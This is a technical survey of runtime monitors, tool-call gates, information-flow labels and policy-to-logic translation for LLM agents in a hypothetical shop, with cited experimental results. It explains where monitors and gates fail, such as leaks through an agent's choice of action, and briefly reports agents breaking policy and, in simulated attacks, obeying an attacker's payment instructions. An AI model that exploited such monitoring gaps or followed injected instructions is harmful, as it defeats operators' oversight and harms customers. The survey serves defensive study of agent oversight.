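Every rule in the catalogue has the form "always P", where P concerns only the present and the past. If a run violates such a rule, P is false at some step n. Whether P holds at step n depends only on the first n events and their times, so P is also false at step n of every other run that begins with the same n events at the same times. Those n events and their times are therefore a bad prefix. Every violating run has such a prefix, so "always P" is a safety property. This remains true when P uses variables, windows or totals, because they depend only on what has already happened.

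The argument fails if P refers to the future, as in "if the agent issues a refund, it eventually emails the customer", because whether P holds at step n then depends on later events.

Alpern and Schneider also show that combining two safety properties with "and" or "or" gives another safety property, so an operator can keep adding rules or offer alternatives. Negating a safety property does not always give another safety property. For example, "the agent never makes a refund" is a safety property, but its negation, "the agent makes a refund at some time", is a liveness property.

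### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor has to report on a run before the run ends. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that "true" and "false" are not enough for this and add "inconclusive". The verdict is false if no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula, true if every continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise.

The verdict on the authentication rule is inconclusive at the start of a conversation. It becomes false if the agent reads an order before `find_user` succeeds. If `find_user` succeeds first, the verdict becomes true and the monitor can stop checking, because "once authenticated" can never become false again. The verdict on the confirmation rule never becomes true, because the agent may still try to refund an order the customer has not confirmed.

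With these verdicts, a monitor can also detect violations of some properties that are not safety properties. One is the *until* version of the authentication rule, which also requires that authentication eventually happens. If the agent reads an order before authentication, the monitor can report a definite violation. Bauer and colleagues prove that the properties on which a monitor may still reach a definite verdict include all safety properties and some others.

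Safety properties do not include "every refund is eventually followed by an email". A monitor's verdict on that property stays inconclusive forever, so it doesn't tell an operator whether a customer is still waiting. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore split "inconclusive" into "possibly violated" and "possibly satisfied".

Xiao and colleagues use a four-valued scheme in which the two provisional verdicts depend on whether the trace so far would satisfy the formula if the run ended there. If a refund must be followed by an email, the requirement is provisionally violated after the refund and provisionally satisfied once the email is sent. When the session ends, the provisional verdict becomes final. This last step finds no new violations of safety properties, because Xiao and colleagues prove that a complete trace violates a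 safety property exactly when some prefix of it has already received the verdict "false".

### What a monitor can enforce

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. Schneider studied monitors that observe a single run and stop it just before a step that would break the policy. He represented such a monitor as a security automaton, which reads each step before the system takes it. The monitor stops the system if the automaton has no transition for that step, and otherwise lets it proceed. The automaton for "no Send after FileRead" has two states. A file read moves it from the first to the second, which has no transition for sending.

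Schneider proves that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The monitor bases its decision on the events of one run, so the policy must be a condition on single runs. The monitor also has no access to future events. If a prefix is unacceptable, the monitor cannot let the run continue on the chance that later events will make it acceptable, because the run might stop there. Every continuation of an unacceptable prefix must therefore count as unacceptable too. Finally, the monitor has to stop an unacceptable run after finitely many steps, so each unacceptable run must have an unacceptable prefix. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

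A monitor can guarantee the email requirement only by refusing every refund. If it allows one, the agent may stop before emailing the customer. Refusing every refund technically enforces the requirement, since a run without refunds needs no emails, but it replaces the shop's policy with a much stricter one.

Agent software usually refuses a single call and lets the model try something else. Schneider considers this variation and finds that a monitor that can either stop the system or notify it can enforce no more policies than one that can only stop it. A monitor that can act on its own can enforce more. In the shop, the software could send the email itself whenever a refund succeeds.

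A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it can't enforce all of them. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may have to wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor could prevent the violation only by stopping time.

Basin and colleagues make this precise by dividing events into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. A policy is enforceable, they prove, exactly when it meets three conditions:

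- Every violating run has a bad prefix that ends in an event the monitor can prevent.
- A program can decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of some compliant run.
- The empty trace complies with the policy.

One example policy forbids a login for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can block the login, so the policy is enforceable. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of a request. This one is not enforceable, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes, which the monitor cannot prevent. For policies written as finite automata or metric formulas without variables, a program can determine whether the policy is enforceable, although this takes a lot of computation in the worst case.

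The gate can refuse the model's calls, but a monitor can only observe the tools' results. The rule "`get_order` never returns a full card number" is a safety property, but a violation occurs only when the result is returned, after the tool has run. The operator can instead require that the agent never sends an email after `get_order` has returned a full card number. The gate can enforce this rule by refusing the call that would send the email.

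In general, a gate can safely enforce a rule of the form "always (call → condition)" if the software can evaluate the condition before the call runs. The condition may refer to earlier results but not to the result of the call itself. Xiao and colleagues build a similar division into their contracts. Tests on results and user messages describe the agent's environment, and tests on calls and their arguments describe the agent. An assumption about the environment may contain only the first kind of test. For example, if a policy service supplies invalid approval data, the report attributes the fault to the service, not the agent.

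Their software can also inspect a result and withhold it from the model. This achieves much of what the operator wanted for `get_order`, because the card number never enters the model's context. It achieves little for `refund` because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, withholding a result does not undo what the tool did. A limit on refunds therefore has to apply to the amount in the request.

### Turning "eventually" into a check at the end

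"Every opened file must eventually be closed", an example from Elkoussy and Perez, is a liveness property, and no gate can enforce it as it stands. But the operator may be content with a slightly different rule, that the agent may not end its session while a file is open:

`always (end_session → for every file f, not (not closed(f) since opened(f)))`

The part in the inner brackets means that the agent has opened f and has not closed it since. The formula refers only to the present and the past, so it expresses a safety property. To enforce it, the software must treat the end of the session as a request that it can refuse. It can intercept any reply without a tool call, which would otherwise end the agent loop, and check for open files. If it finds any, it can send the model a list of them. Xiao and colleagues' software similarly sends the model a message about each outstanding requirement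 at the end of a session, and a requirement that remains unmet counts as a violation.

For some requirements, the operator can set a stricter rule, such as requiring the agent's next call after a refund to be the email to the customer. The gate then blocks every other call until the agent sends the email. This prevents long delays, but also prevents the agent from looking up anything else the email should mention.

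The end-of-session rule is weaker than the original in one respect, because an agent that never ends its session satisfies the rule even if it leaves every file open. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found such agents by searching the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. The search program reported 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed by hand 68 of them in 47 projects. In one project, the loop continued for as long as the model's reply contained a tool call, so only the model's output could end it.

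Most agent frameworks offer a limit on the number of turns, which guarantees that a run ends if the developer sets the limit and it covers the right loop. However, the limit can cut off a run while a file is open. Rules such as "close each file within 20 calls" have the same problem. A monitor can enforce this rule by halting the agent after the twentieth call. The trace then contains no violation, but the file is never closed. A better design reserves the last few turns for closing files and uses ordinary code to close any that remain open. Ordinary code is also the only remedy when the customer closes the browser or the server crashes, because no gate can prevent those endings.

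Another drawback of end-of-session rules is that they can conflict with rules that forbid calls. Rules that only forbid calls never conflict with each other, because an agent can satisfy them all by making no more calls. But an end-of-session rule can forbid the agent to stop until it makes a call that another rule forbids. Suppose the shop requires an email for every refund before the session may end, and a colleague adds the rule "no email after reading an order". An agent that reads an order and refunds it can then neither send the email nor end the session without breaking a rule.

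Xiao and colleagues check a set of rules for conflicts by testing whether all of them can hold together. That test would miss this trap, because a conversation about opening hours satisfies both rules. To find the trap, a checker has to search for a gate state from which no permitted sequence of calls leads to the end of the session. This verifies that the session can still end from every state the agent can reach, which is a branching requirement, like the one about handing the customer over to a human.

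## Requirements that one run cannot settle

The safety rules so far each apply to one run at a time, but some secrecy rules do not. Suppose every account record in the shop has a field `under_review`, which is true if the fraud team is investigating the customer. The agent receives this field from `find_user`, but customers must not be able to learn from the agent whether they are under investigation.

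Suppose also that the policy lets the agent do either of two things after a customer confirms a refund: pay at once, or email a standard message promising a reply within two days. In the following two runs, the customers write the same messages about identical orders.

```
run 1  find_user (under_review: false), get_order(7), confirmed(7), refund(7)
run 2  find_user (under_review: true), get_order(7), confirmed(7), send_email(standard)
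```

Both runs obey every rule in the shop's policy, and neither the refund nor the email contains anything from the field. But if the agent always chooses its tool this way, a customer who receives the standard message can conclude that the shop is investigating them.

### Properties of sets of runs

This agent violates noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. In its simplest form, noninterference requires two runs that differ only in a secret to look the same to an outsider. It is a condition on the set of all runs an agent can produce. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term hyperproperty for such conditions in 2008.

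Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys the logics for stating them. The best known, HyperLTL, adds "for all runs" and "for some run" to linear temporal logic. In it, the shop's requirement is roughly

`for all runs r and s: same_inputs(r, s) → always same_outputs(r, s)`

The inputs are everything except the secret, and the outputs are whatever the customer can see. The requirement is called a 2-safety property because a violation consists of two finite traces, whereas a single bad prefix is enough to violate an ordinary safety property.

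A model checker can search for such a pair by running two copies of the transition system side by side. Finkbeiner reports that the problem is decidable for finite systems, and that formulas with only "for all" quantifiers are among those that take the least computation to check. The simple agent loop fails this check immediately, because one copy of the model can choose `refund` while the other chooses `send_email`.

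The formula is also too strict for a language model that samples its replies. It rejects an agent that ignores `under_review` and picks between the refund and the email at random, because the agent's runs differ even though they reveal nothing. Generalized noninterference accepts this agent, since it requires only that anything the customer might see with one value of the secret is also possible with the other. But this requirement is too weak, because it also accepts an agent that immediately refunds 99% of ordinary customers and 1% of those under review. A useful definition for agents that sample their replies has to compare probabilities.

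### Why a monitor of one run cannot decide

Run 1 could come from an agent that pays every confirmed refund at once or from one that checks `under_review` first. Only the second agent reveals the secret. A monitor given only this trace must give both agents the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Run 2 poses the same problem, because an agent that always sends the standard message would also produce it.

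Recording a run in more detail does not settle whether a field affected what the agent did. That depends on what the agent would have done if the field had been different, and no event in the run shows this. The model's written reasoning might mention the field, but it can also leave out the model's reason for acting.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply this argument to guards that approve an agent's actions one at a time. They define a compositional authorization failure as a run, or a pair of runs, in which every action passes its local check but which violates the policy as a whole. In their main example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. The definition has two parameters:

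- D is the part of the private context that the assistant may use, here whether each slot is free.
- α is the part of its output that matters to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reasons given.

The requirement is that two runs with the same task and the same D have the same α. A single run always satisfies it, because it can only be compared with itself. A monitor that never flags a compliant run therefore cannot flag any run, so it detects no violations. This theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and Pandey and colleagues describe its ingredients as classical. A designer who wants to detect such leaks must therefore accept false alarms, audit the agent offline with varied secrets, or compare runs during operation.

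### Which requirements need a second run

Pandey and colleagues divide a policy into five concerns (intent, purpose, provenance, consent and delegation), which they subdivide into eight classes. The table gives an example of a violation in the shop for each class.

| Class | Violation in the shop | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The agent changes an address when asked only for a refund | The user's task |
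| Purpose, labelled | It uses data marked "fraud checks only" for marketing | Purpose labels |
| Purpose, relational | Runs 1 and 2 | A second run |
| Provenance, by path | It copies an address from a stranger's email into an account | The origin of each value |
| Provenance, labelled flow | It emails a customer text derived from a secret field | Secrecy labels |
| Consent, one action | It shares an order without the customer's agreement | The scope of the consent |
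| Consent, cumulative | It shares permitted details that together exceed the agreed limit | A running total |
| Delegation | It uses a manager's permission without rechecking it | Current permissions |

A monitor that sees only one run can detect violations of six of these classes exactly, and of labelled flow with some false alarms. Only relational purpose requires a second run. In a test of cumulative consent, Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard. A guard that compared each action with the user's purpose left 20 violations, while one that tracked the total within each run left none and blocked no harmless runs.

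Pandey and colleagues also prove that a second run is unnecessary exactly when any two runs that the other four concerns permit, if they have the same task and the same D, also have the same α. In that case, single-run rules can express the whole policy. Otherwise, no rule about single runs is equivalent to it.

The shop could eliminate every such pair by removing the agent's discretion. After a confirmation, the gate would allow only `refund`, keep the session open until `refund` is called, and restrict messages to fixed templates in a fixed order. These are safety properties that a gate can enforce, but they leave the language model very little to decide.

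In the main experiment, nine language models judged ten versions of the scheduling leak, three times each. A solver found the leaking pair of runs by searching two copies of a small model of the assistant. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in any of their 30 cases, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in 3 of 30. All nine blocked an openly forbidden email every time. When they saw both runs together, eight judges flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17.

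The theorem made the failure on single actions unavoidable, so the more informative result is that a model can miss a leak even when given both runs. Because the counts include no harmless pairs, they do not measure the comparison's false alarm rate.

### Labels as a substitute

Many systems replace noninterference with a stricter rule about single runs. They attach labels to data and refuse any call that would send secret data to someone not allowed to read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, FIDES. One type of label lists the permitted readers. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read text that draws on both.

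Software cannot easily tell which parts of the context a model used for a reply. In the basic version of the method, each reply therefore inherits the restrictions of the whole context. Once `find_user` returns `under_review` with the label "staff only", everything the model writes is also "staff only", and the gate blocks it from being emailed to the customer. Paraphrasing or encoding the secret does not remove the label, because the label depends on what the model has read.

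Costa and colleagues prove that such tracking can catch every labelled flow, in the table's terms. This guarantee is called explicit secrecy, and it means that for any fixed sequence of operations, changing the secret does not change the data an outsider can see.

They also block harmless calls. An email about delivery times contains nothing from the secret field, but the gate refuses it if the model wrote it after reading the field. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell for agents that tracks labels, and lists several ways the shell overestimates influence. The shell counts a file as read if a command only opens it. It also combines the labels of all of a command's inputs, so a file that the command reads last restricts the files it wrote earlier.

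Labels can still be much more selective than the alternatives. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh reduced requests for human approval per completed task by a factor of 5.8 compared with a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. Flowsh's task completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

The more serious gap is that explicit secrecy does not cover the agent's choice of sequence. Suppose the shop stores the standard message as a template with a public label, and the agent sends it by reference. No secret value reaches the customer in run 1 or run 2, so both pass the check, even though the choice between them reveals the field. If the shop labels the template "staff only", the gate blocks the email in run 2 but may allow the refund in run 1. Customers under review then receive nothing, which reveals the field just as clearly.

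The gate would have to treat the agent's choices as secret too to close this gap. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because it essentially forbids any call with publicly visible effects after a call that may have read a secret. In the shop, the agent could not refund or email anyone after calling `find_user`.

Systems that run a written program and label its variables can also miss influence that passes through choices. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that in CaMeL, one such system, a variable can stay labeled "trusted" even though its value depends on an untrusted condition, particularly when the program skips a branch that would have changed the variable.

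### Keeping the secret from the model

A simpler solution is to delete `under_review` from the result of `find_user` before the model reads it. "The field never enters the model's context" is a safety property that the surrounding software can enforce. It implies noninterference as long as no tool reintroduces the secret, as `refund` would if it returned an error for customers under review. If the model's context is the same in both conversations, the model chooses its next call with the same probabilities. If the tools then return the same results, the contexts remain the same, and the argument repeats for the next step.

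*AgentSecBench* (2026) also concludes that removing unauthorised data or tools before the model generates its output is enforceable, unlike instructions in a prompt. In its tests of two Qwen3 models, the remaining risk depended on whether the software had removed the unauthorised data or tool.

FIDES uses a less drastic method, replacing restricted results with variable names that the model can pass to other tools without reading the contents. If the agent needs information about the contents, a separate model without tools can answer a yes-or-no question, which reveals at most one bit. With GPT-4o and the label checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic version of the method. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) builds separate conversations into a small programming language for agents and proves a noninterference theorem for the whole language, with the proof checked in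 the proof assistant Lean.

### Comparing runs of a model that samples

Some agents need secret information to do their job. A scheduling assistant, for example, may have to know that an interview cannot be moved. An operator can test such an agent by repeating a conversation with different secrets and comparing what an outsider would see.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, give a definition of noninterference that suits such a test. For every public context and every two secrets a and b, it requires

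`distance(outputs with secret a, outputs with secret b) ≤ δ`

Here "outputs" means the probability distribution over everything that leaves the system. The distance, called total variation, is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same set of outcomes. Suppose the agent immediately refunds 90% of ordinary customers and 60% of those under review, and emails the rest. The distance is then 0.3. An outsider who initially thinks both values of the field are equally likely can guess the field correctly 65% of the time after seeing one outcome, instead of 50%.

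The PACE system checks each tool call just before it runs. Its designers use this definition as a standard for comparison and do not claim that PACE meets it for any δ. One reason is that an outsider may be able to see a refusal, as with the blocked email above.

A test can only estimate the distance. If an agent issues 18 refunds in 20 runs with one value and 12 in 20 runs with the other, it may be leaking, but an agent that ignores the field could also produce these counts by chance. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves that no finite number of runs establishes a violation with certainty if both secrets can lead to the same set of outputs. Reliably detecting a difference of ε can take on the order of 1/ε² runs per secret. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 11 runs for a difference of 0.3 and 10,000 for a difference of 0.01.

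The operator must also decide what to compare. Two replies from a language model nearly always differ in wording, so a rule that flags any difference would flag almost everything. In Xu's experiments, monitors that compared just the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless cases. Even a comparison of full replies can miss what an outsider learns from network traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that patterns in encrypted traffic can reveal which agent someone is using and, from that, their type of occupation.

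When Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling assistant, their first analysis found a stable difference between its responses under the two secrets. The assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions, but the analysis had counted an incidental difference in wording. After correcting this, they found no leak in 80 episodes. This is evidence against large leaks, but Xu estimates that even 80 runs per secret could miss a difference of less than about ten percentage points.

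Asking a model to predict a second run would take less computation than performing one. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) replaces a suspicious source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the same tool call. This takes one extra model call per check, but the answer is a prediction, and its confidence score is the model's own estimate. Such predictions may be unreliable, since Xu's monitors were right only 50.4% of the time when they predicted the second run, no better than chance, and 90% of the time when they received a real second run and a rule for comparing it. However, Xu's monitors had to predict a stored value, which may be harder than predicting a tool call.

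Actually running the agent a second time requires simulated tools, because with real ones it could refund the same camera twice. Second runs also cover only the conversations that the tester chooses, whereas the definition in *PACE* covers every public context. An agent that treats customers under review differently only when they mention a lawyer would pass any test in which nobody mentions one.

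## Translating written plans and policies into formal models

A model checker needs a transition system and a formula, but agents usually write their plans in English, and so do operators with their policies. A person can translate a shop agent's plan by hand, but if the agent writes a new plan for every customer, a language model has to do the translating, and a mistranslation can make the check worthless. Writing plans as program code avoids part of this problem.

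### From a written plan to NuSMV

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate written plans into input for the model checker NuSMV. The translation has four parts:

1. Each fact becomes a variable that is true or false.
2. The starting situation gives each variable its initial value.
3. Each action becomes a guarded transition. The guard is the action's precondition, and the transition changes the variables that the action affects.
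4. A variable called `stage` counts through the plan, so that the actions happen in the written order.

Take the plan "Look up the customer, read the order, refund it". The translation looks like this:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  stage : {s0, s1, s2, done};
  auth : boolean;  order_read : boolean;  refunded : boolean;
ASSIGN
  init(stage) := s0;           init(auth) := FALSE;
  init(order_read) := FALSE;   init(refunded) := FALSE;
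  next(stage)      := case stage = s0 : s1;  stage = s1 : s2;  TRUE : done;  esac;
  next(auth)       := case stage = s0 : TRUE;               TRUE : auth;        esac;
  next(order_read) := case stage = s1 & auth : TRUE;        TRUE : order_read;  esac;
  next(refunded)   := case stage = s2 & order_read : TRUE;  TRUE : refunded;    esac;
LTLSPEC F refunded
```

In each `case`, the first condition that holds determines the variable's next value, and the last entry is the default. The final line is the property, and `F` means "eventually". `auth` becomes true after the first step, `order_read` after the second and `refunded` after the third, so the property holds.

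If the plan reads the order before it looks up the customer, `auth` is still false at that point, so `order_read` and `refunded` never become true. NuSMV then reports that the plan fails.

### What the GPT-5 result measures

Ramani and colleagues tested the method on a simplified task from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, in which each plan is either valid or invalid. They also asked the same models to judge the plans without NuSMV.

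| Method | Undecided | Accuracy on decided plans | "Valid" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% |

A plan counts as undecided if its translation had errors that prevented parsing. The accuracy figures exclude these plans. If they counted as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV would be right on about 89% of all plans. Most of its wrong verdicts were rejections of good plans. The method also took three times as long as asking GPT-5 directly.

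On this task, the formal check made the results worse. This isn't very surprising, because the plans are fixed sequences of actions with stated preconditions, and GPT-5 can step through such a sequence unaided. A model checker is more useful when a plan has branches and loops, because it covers every path.

The test is also weak evidence about safety, because the property it checked was that the plan reaches its goal, which places no limits on what happens along the way. A correct verdict doesn't prove that the translation was correct either, because a faulty model can still give the right yes-or-no answer. Ramani and colleagues found that some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan meant, but they did not measure how often this happened.

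Finally, the same language model wrote both the transition system and the formula, so one error can affect both. If GPT-5 wrongly treats an order number as proof of a customer's identity, it may set `auth` to true as soon as the customer supplies one. A formula that relies on `auth` then holds, and the check misses the error.

### A valid proof about the wrong shop

Dantas and colleagues call the result of such a mistake "false assurance". The checker correctly reports no violation, but the model or the formula does not match what people meant. The NuSMV translation above can produce false assurance.

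Suppose the operator adds the authentication rule as `G (order_read -> auth)`, where `G` means "always". NuSMV confirms the rule for both the original plan and the plan that reads the order first. In the model, reading an order has no effect unless `auth` is true, so `order_read` can never become true without authentication. The proof therefore applies only to a shop whose tools enforce the rule themselves. The real `get_order` does not check authentication, which is why the agent in Sofia Li's case could read an order without calling `find_user`.

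English can use the same words to describe when a tool works and when an agent is allowed to use it, so the two are easy to confuse. For example, "The customer must be authenticated before the agent reads an order" could mean that the tool works only after authentication, or that the agent is allowed to use it only then. The first meaning belongs in the model and the second in the formula.

Stating the rule in terms of the call instead of its effect fixes this. In the original plan, the agent calls `get_order` at stage `s1`, so the rule is `G (stage = s1 -> auth)`. In the reordered plan, the call comes at stage `s0`, and `G (stage = s0 -> auth)` fails immediately.

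### Asking the user to review the rules

In *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), the user reviews the rules before the plan is checked. In one scenario, a counsellor must escort family members to a therapy room one at a time without leaving certain pairs alone together. GPT-4 drafts a plan, and a template-based translator turns the user's constraints into formulas. The system then translates each formula back into English so that the user can confirm or correct it, and the user sets how strict the rule should be with a slider. The model checker PRISM checks the plan, and the system reports any violations to the user and to GPT-4, which revises the plan.

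In a study with 12 participants, Lee and colleagues removed some of these features to see what each contributed. Participants rated the plans' quality and their own control over the process higher with model checking, but these ratings don't measure how often people notice a wrong translation. The English version can also mislead people if the language model restates the original request instead of explaining what the formula means.

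*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sliders, which set strictness numerically, confused users, and replaces them with a choice between hard and soft rules. A model checker checks the hard rules, and a language model judges the soft ones. In the shop, all the ordering rules would have to be hard.

### How accurate translations are now

Dantas and colleagues describe translation as the bottleneck of the whole field. Their main evidence is a pair of benchmark results from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested models from 2024 on translation into a planning language. Only 24.8% of GPT-4o's translations were semantically correct when it was given no examples, and a version of Gemma 2 27B trained for the task reached 34.2%.

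PDDL is a language that describes a planning problem by its objects, starting state, goal and possible actions. Zuo and colleagues gave language models the actions and an English description of a problem, such as stacking blocks in a certain way, to translate into PDDL. An algorithm then tested whether each translation was equivalent to the correct one, even if it was written differently. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well-formed and 94.4% had a solution. A planner would therefore have found a plan nearly every time, but usually for the wrong problem. Many of the errors occurred because the models added object types that the problem did not use.

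Newer models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) used the same equivalence test on samples of about 60 problems, with up to two rounds of repair.

| Model | Correct without an example | Correct with one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

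The 2024 range is therefore out of date for strong models on this task. But the task is fairly easy, because the descriptions closely follow the structure of the answer. On problems that involve time or quantities, GPT-5.5 matched the reference translation in only 7% to 13% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 22% to 25%. These figures probably understate the models' ability, because a correct translation can differ from the reference, and Rosa and colleagues had no equivalence test for such problems.

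Recent evidence is more limited for translation into temporal logic, the language of the shop's rules. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialised translator whose formulas were well-formed 93.7% of the time but had the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. GPT-4o, given five examples, got the meaning right 14.7% of the time on the same test. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from real software documents. They conclude that general-purpose models are becoming useful assistants for this work, with people still involved.

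Even rare translation errors add up over a whole policy. Xiao and colleagues found 37 checkable rules in τ²-bench. If a model translated each rule correctly 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 37 right only about 47% of the time.

### Compiling a policy into a gate

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a written policy into a gate that allows or refuses each tool call. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses, and a language model, Gemma 4 26B, proposes rules for each clause. Code then checks the proposed rules and writes out those that pass. Each rule lists the tools it covers, a condition, and the original policy sentence, so that people can compare the rule with its source.

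The model chooses from a fixed list of conditions that people have already coded, such as "the user has confirmed", instead of writing formulas freely. It can write only rules of the form "block when this condition holds", and ordinary code determines whether each rule is a ban or a precondition. Yu and colleagues introduced this restriction after an earlier version reversed some rules and blocked exactly what the policy allowed. They have the model translate the policy five times and keep only the rules that appear in a majority of the translations.

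The static checks compare each proposed rule with the list of tools and their arguments. They also use two small tables of the tools that can satisfy each condition and the arguments it reads. They don't use a language model or theorem prover. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposals for τ²-bench's airline policy and 7 of 53 for its retail policy.

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
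|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Authentication is required even for the lookup that authenticates | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation for harmless calls | The customer must say yes before the agent checks a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| Missing argument | The condition needs an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Impossible condition | Authentication is required, but no tool can authenticate | 5 | 0 |
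| No specific tool | The rule covers "all tools" and cannot be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |

When Yu and colleagues turned off the checks and the vote on a saved set of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. One of the retail rules would have blocked every conversation. Because each check covers only one rule at a time, two rules can still deadlock if each blocks the tool that the other needs.

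The finished gate had 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. Among calls that change data, the share that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. The airline agent also made a third as many such calls, because the gate refused many of its attempts.

### Errors of meaning that static checks miss

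A formal rule can refer to real tools with the right arguments and still misrepresent the policy. In a trial with a telecom policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a rule against sending payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every static check, although it forbade the only payment requests the policy allowed.

Other rules block actions that the policy allows. The airline's policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, so the compiled rule blocks the tool that updates flights. But changing cabin requires the same tool, and the policy allows cabin changes even in basic economy. In a sample of successful runs, the rule blocked 15 attempts, all of them to change only the cabin. At least four of these refusals were wrong. A language model acting as judge objected to the other 11 attempts for separate reasons,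 such as how the agent had presented the price.

Translation can also omit clauses. The compiler proposed rules for only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Two clauses that it never encoded account for 21 of the 40 violations that got past the retail gate. One of these clauses restricts where a refund can go. Without it, the gate could let through the PayPal refund that Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted.

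The code for a condition may check less than the condition's name suggests. In a banking test, one rule required that the user had requested each change, but its code treated any payment to a known recipient as requested. In 8 of 288 simulated attacks, the agent followed an attacker's instructions and paid someone already in the user's transaction history.

Sometimes a policy has more than one reasonable meaning. If an airline customer says yes to a list of three changes, that could count as one confirmation or three, and no check of the formula can show which the airline intended. Yu and colleagues report that without the gate, the airline agent's violation rate is 66.3% if each change needs its own yes, and 36.8% if one yes covers the list.

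### Finding mistranslations

Human review works better for policies than for plans, because an operator can review ten rules once but can't review a new plan for every customer. The review is easier when the operator can see which words produced each part of a formula. Newcomb and Ochoa describe NL2Spec, a tool that shows these pairs and lets the user correct one without rewriting the whole formula.

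But reviewers can make the same mistakes as the translator. Yu and colleagues' hand-written airline rules contained the same basic economy error as the compiled ones, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it. Their hand-written retail rules also missed violations of two clauses. Yu and colleagues added two rules after an audit exposed the gap, and the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the gate had not changed.

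Having a language model do the review is also risky. Rosa and colleagues found that a GPT-4.1 mini reviewer agreed with their own verdicts in only 13 of 24 cases and accepted three wrong translations.

People can use example traces to check what a formula means without reading the formula. Suppose the authentication rule has three translations: the intended `always (get_order → once auth)`, the *until* version, and one that requires only an earlier *request* to `find_user`.

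| Trace | Intended | *until* | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup succeeds, then the agent reads the order | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The agent reads the order, then the lookup succeeds | violation | violation | violation |
| The customer asks about opening hours and leaves | allowed | violation | allowed |
| The lookup fails, then the agent reads the order | violation | violation | allowed |

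The formulas all give the same result on the two most obvious examples, in the top rows. Only the less obvious examples below them show that two of the formulas are wrong.

The operator can take some of these examples from runs already recorded. Yu and colleagues replay their compiled rules over runs in which an agent without a gate completed its task, and flag any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool. The reversed telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, so the replay flagged it, but the basic economy rule stayed below the threshold. Successful runs also expose overly strict rules much better than weak ones, because a weak rule refuses nothing that it should allow. To find weak rules, the operator needs examples of runs that should fail.

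Checking whether several translations agree takes less work, but it measures consistency, not correctness. Newcomb and Ochoa have each model translate a requirement five times and calculate the share of the ten possible pairs that agree. If four translations match and one differs, six pairs agree and the score is 0.6. Five identical formulas score 1 even if they are all wrong. Models do repeat errors in this way. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, five proposals from Gemma and five from a larger commercial model attached a clause about insurance to a tool that lacked the necessary argument.

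Disagreement between two translations of a policy is more informative than agreement, because a checker can search for a trace that one allows and the other forbids. The operator then needs no knowledge of logic to decide whether that trace should be allowed, for example whether the agent may read an order after a failed lookup.

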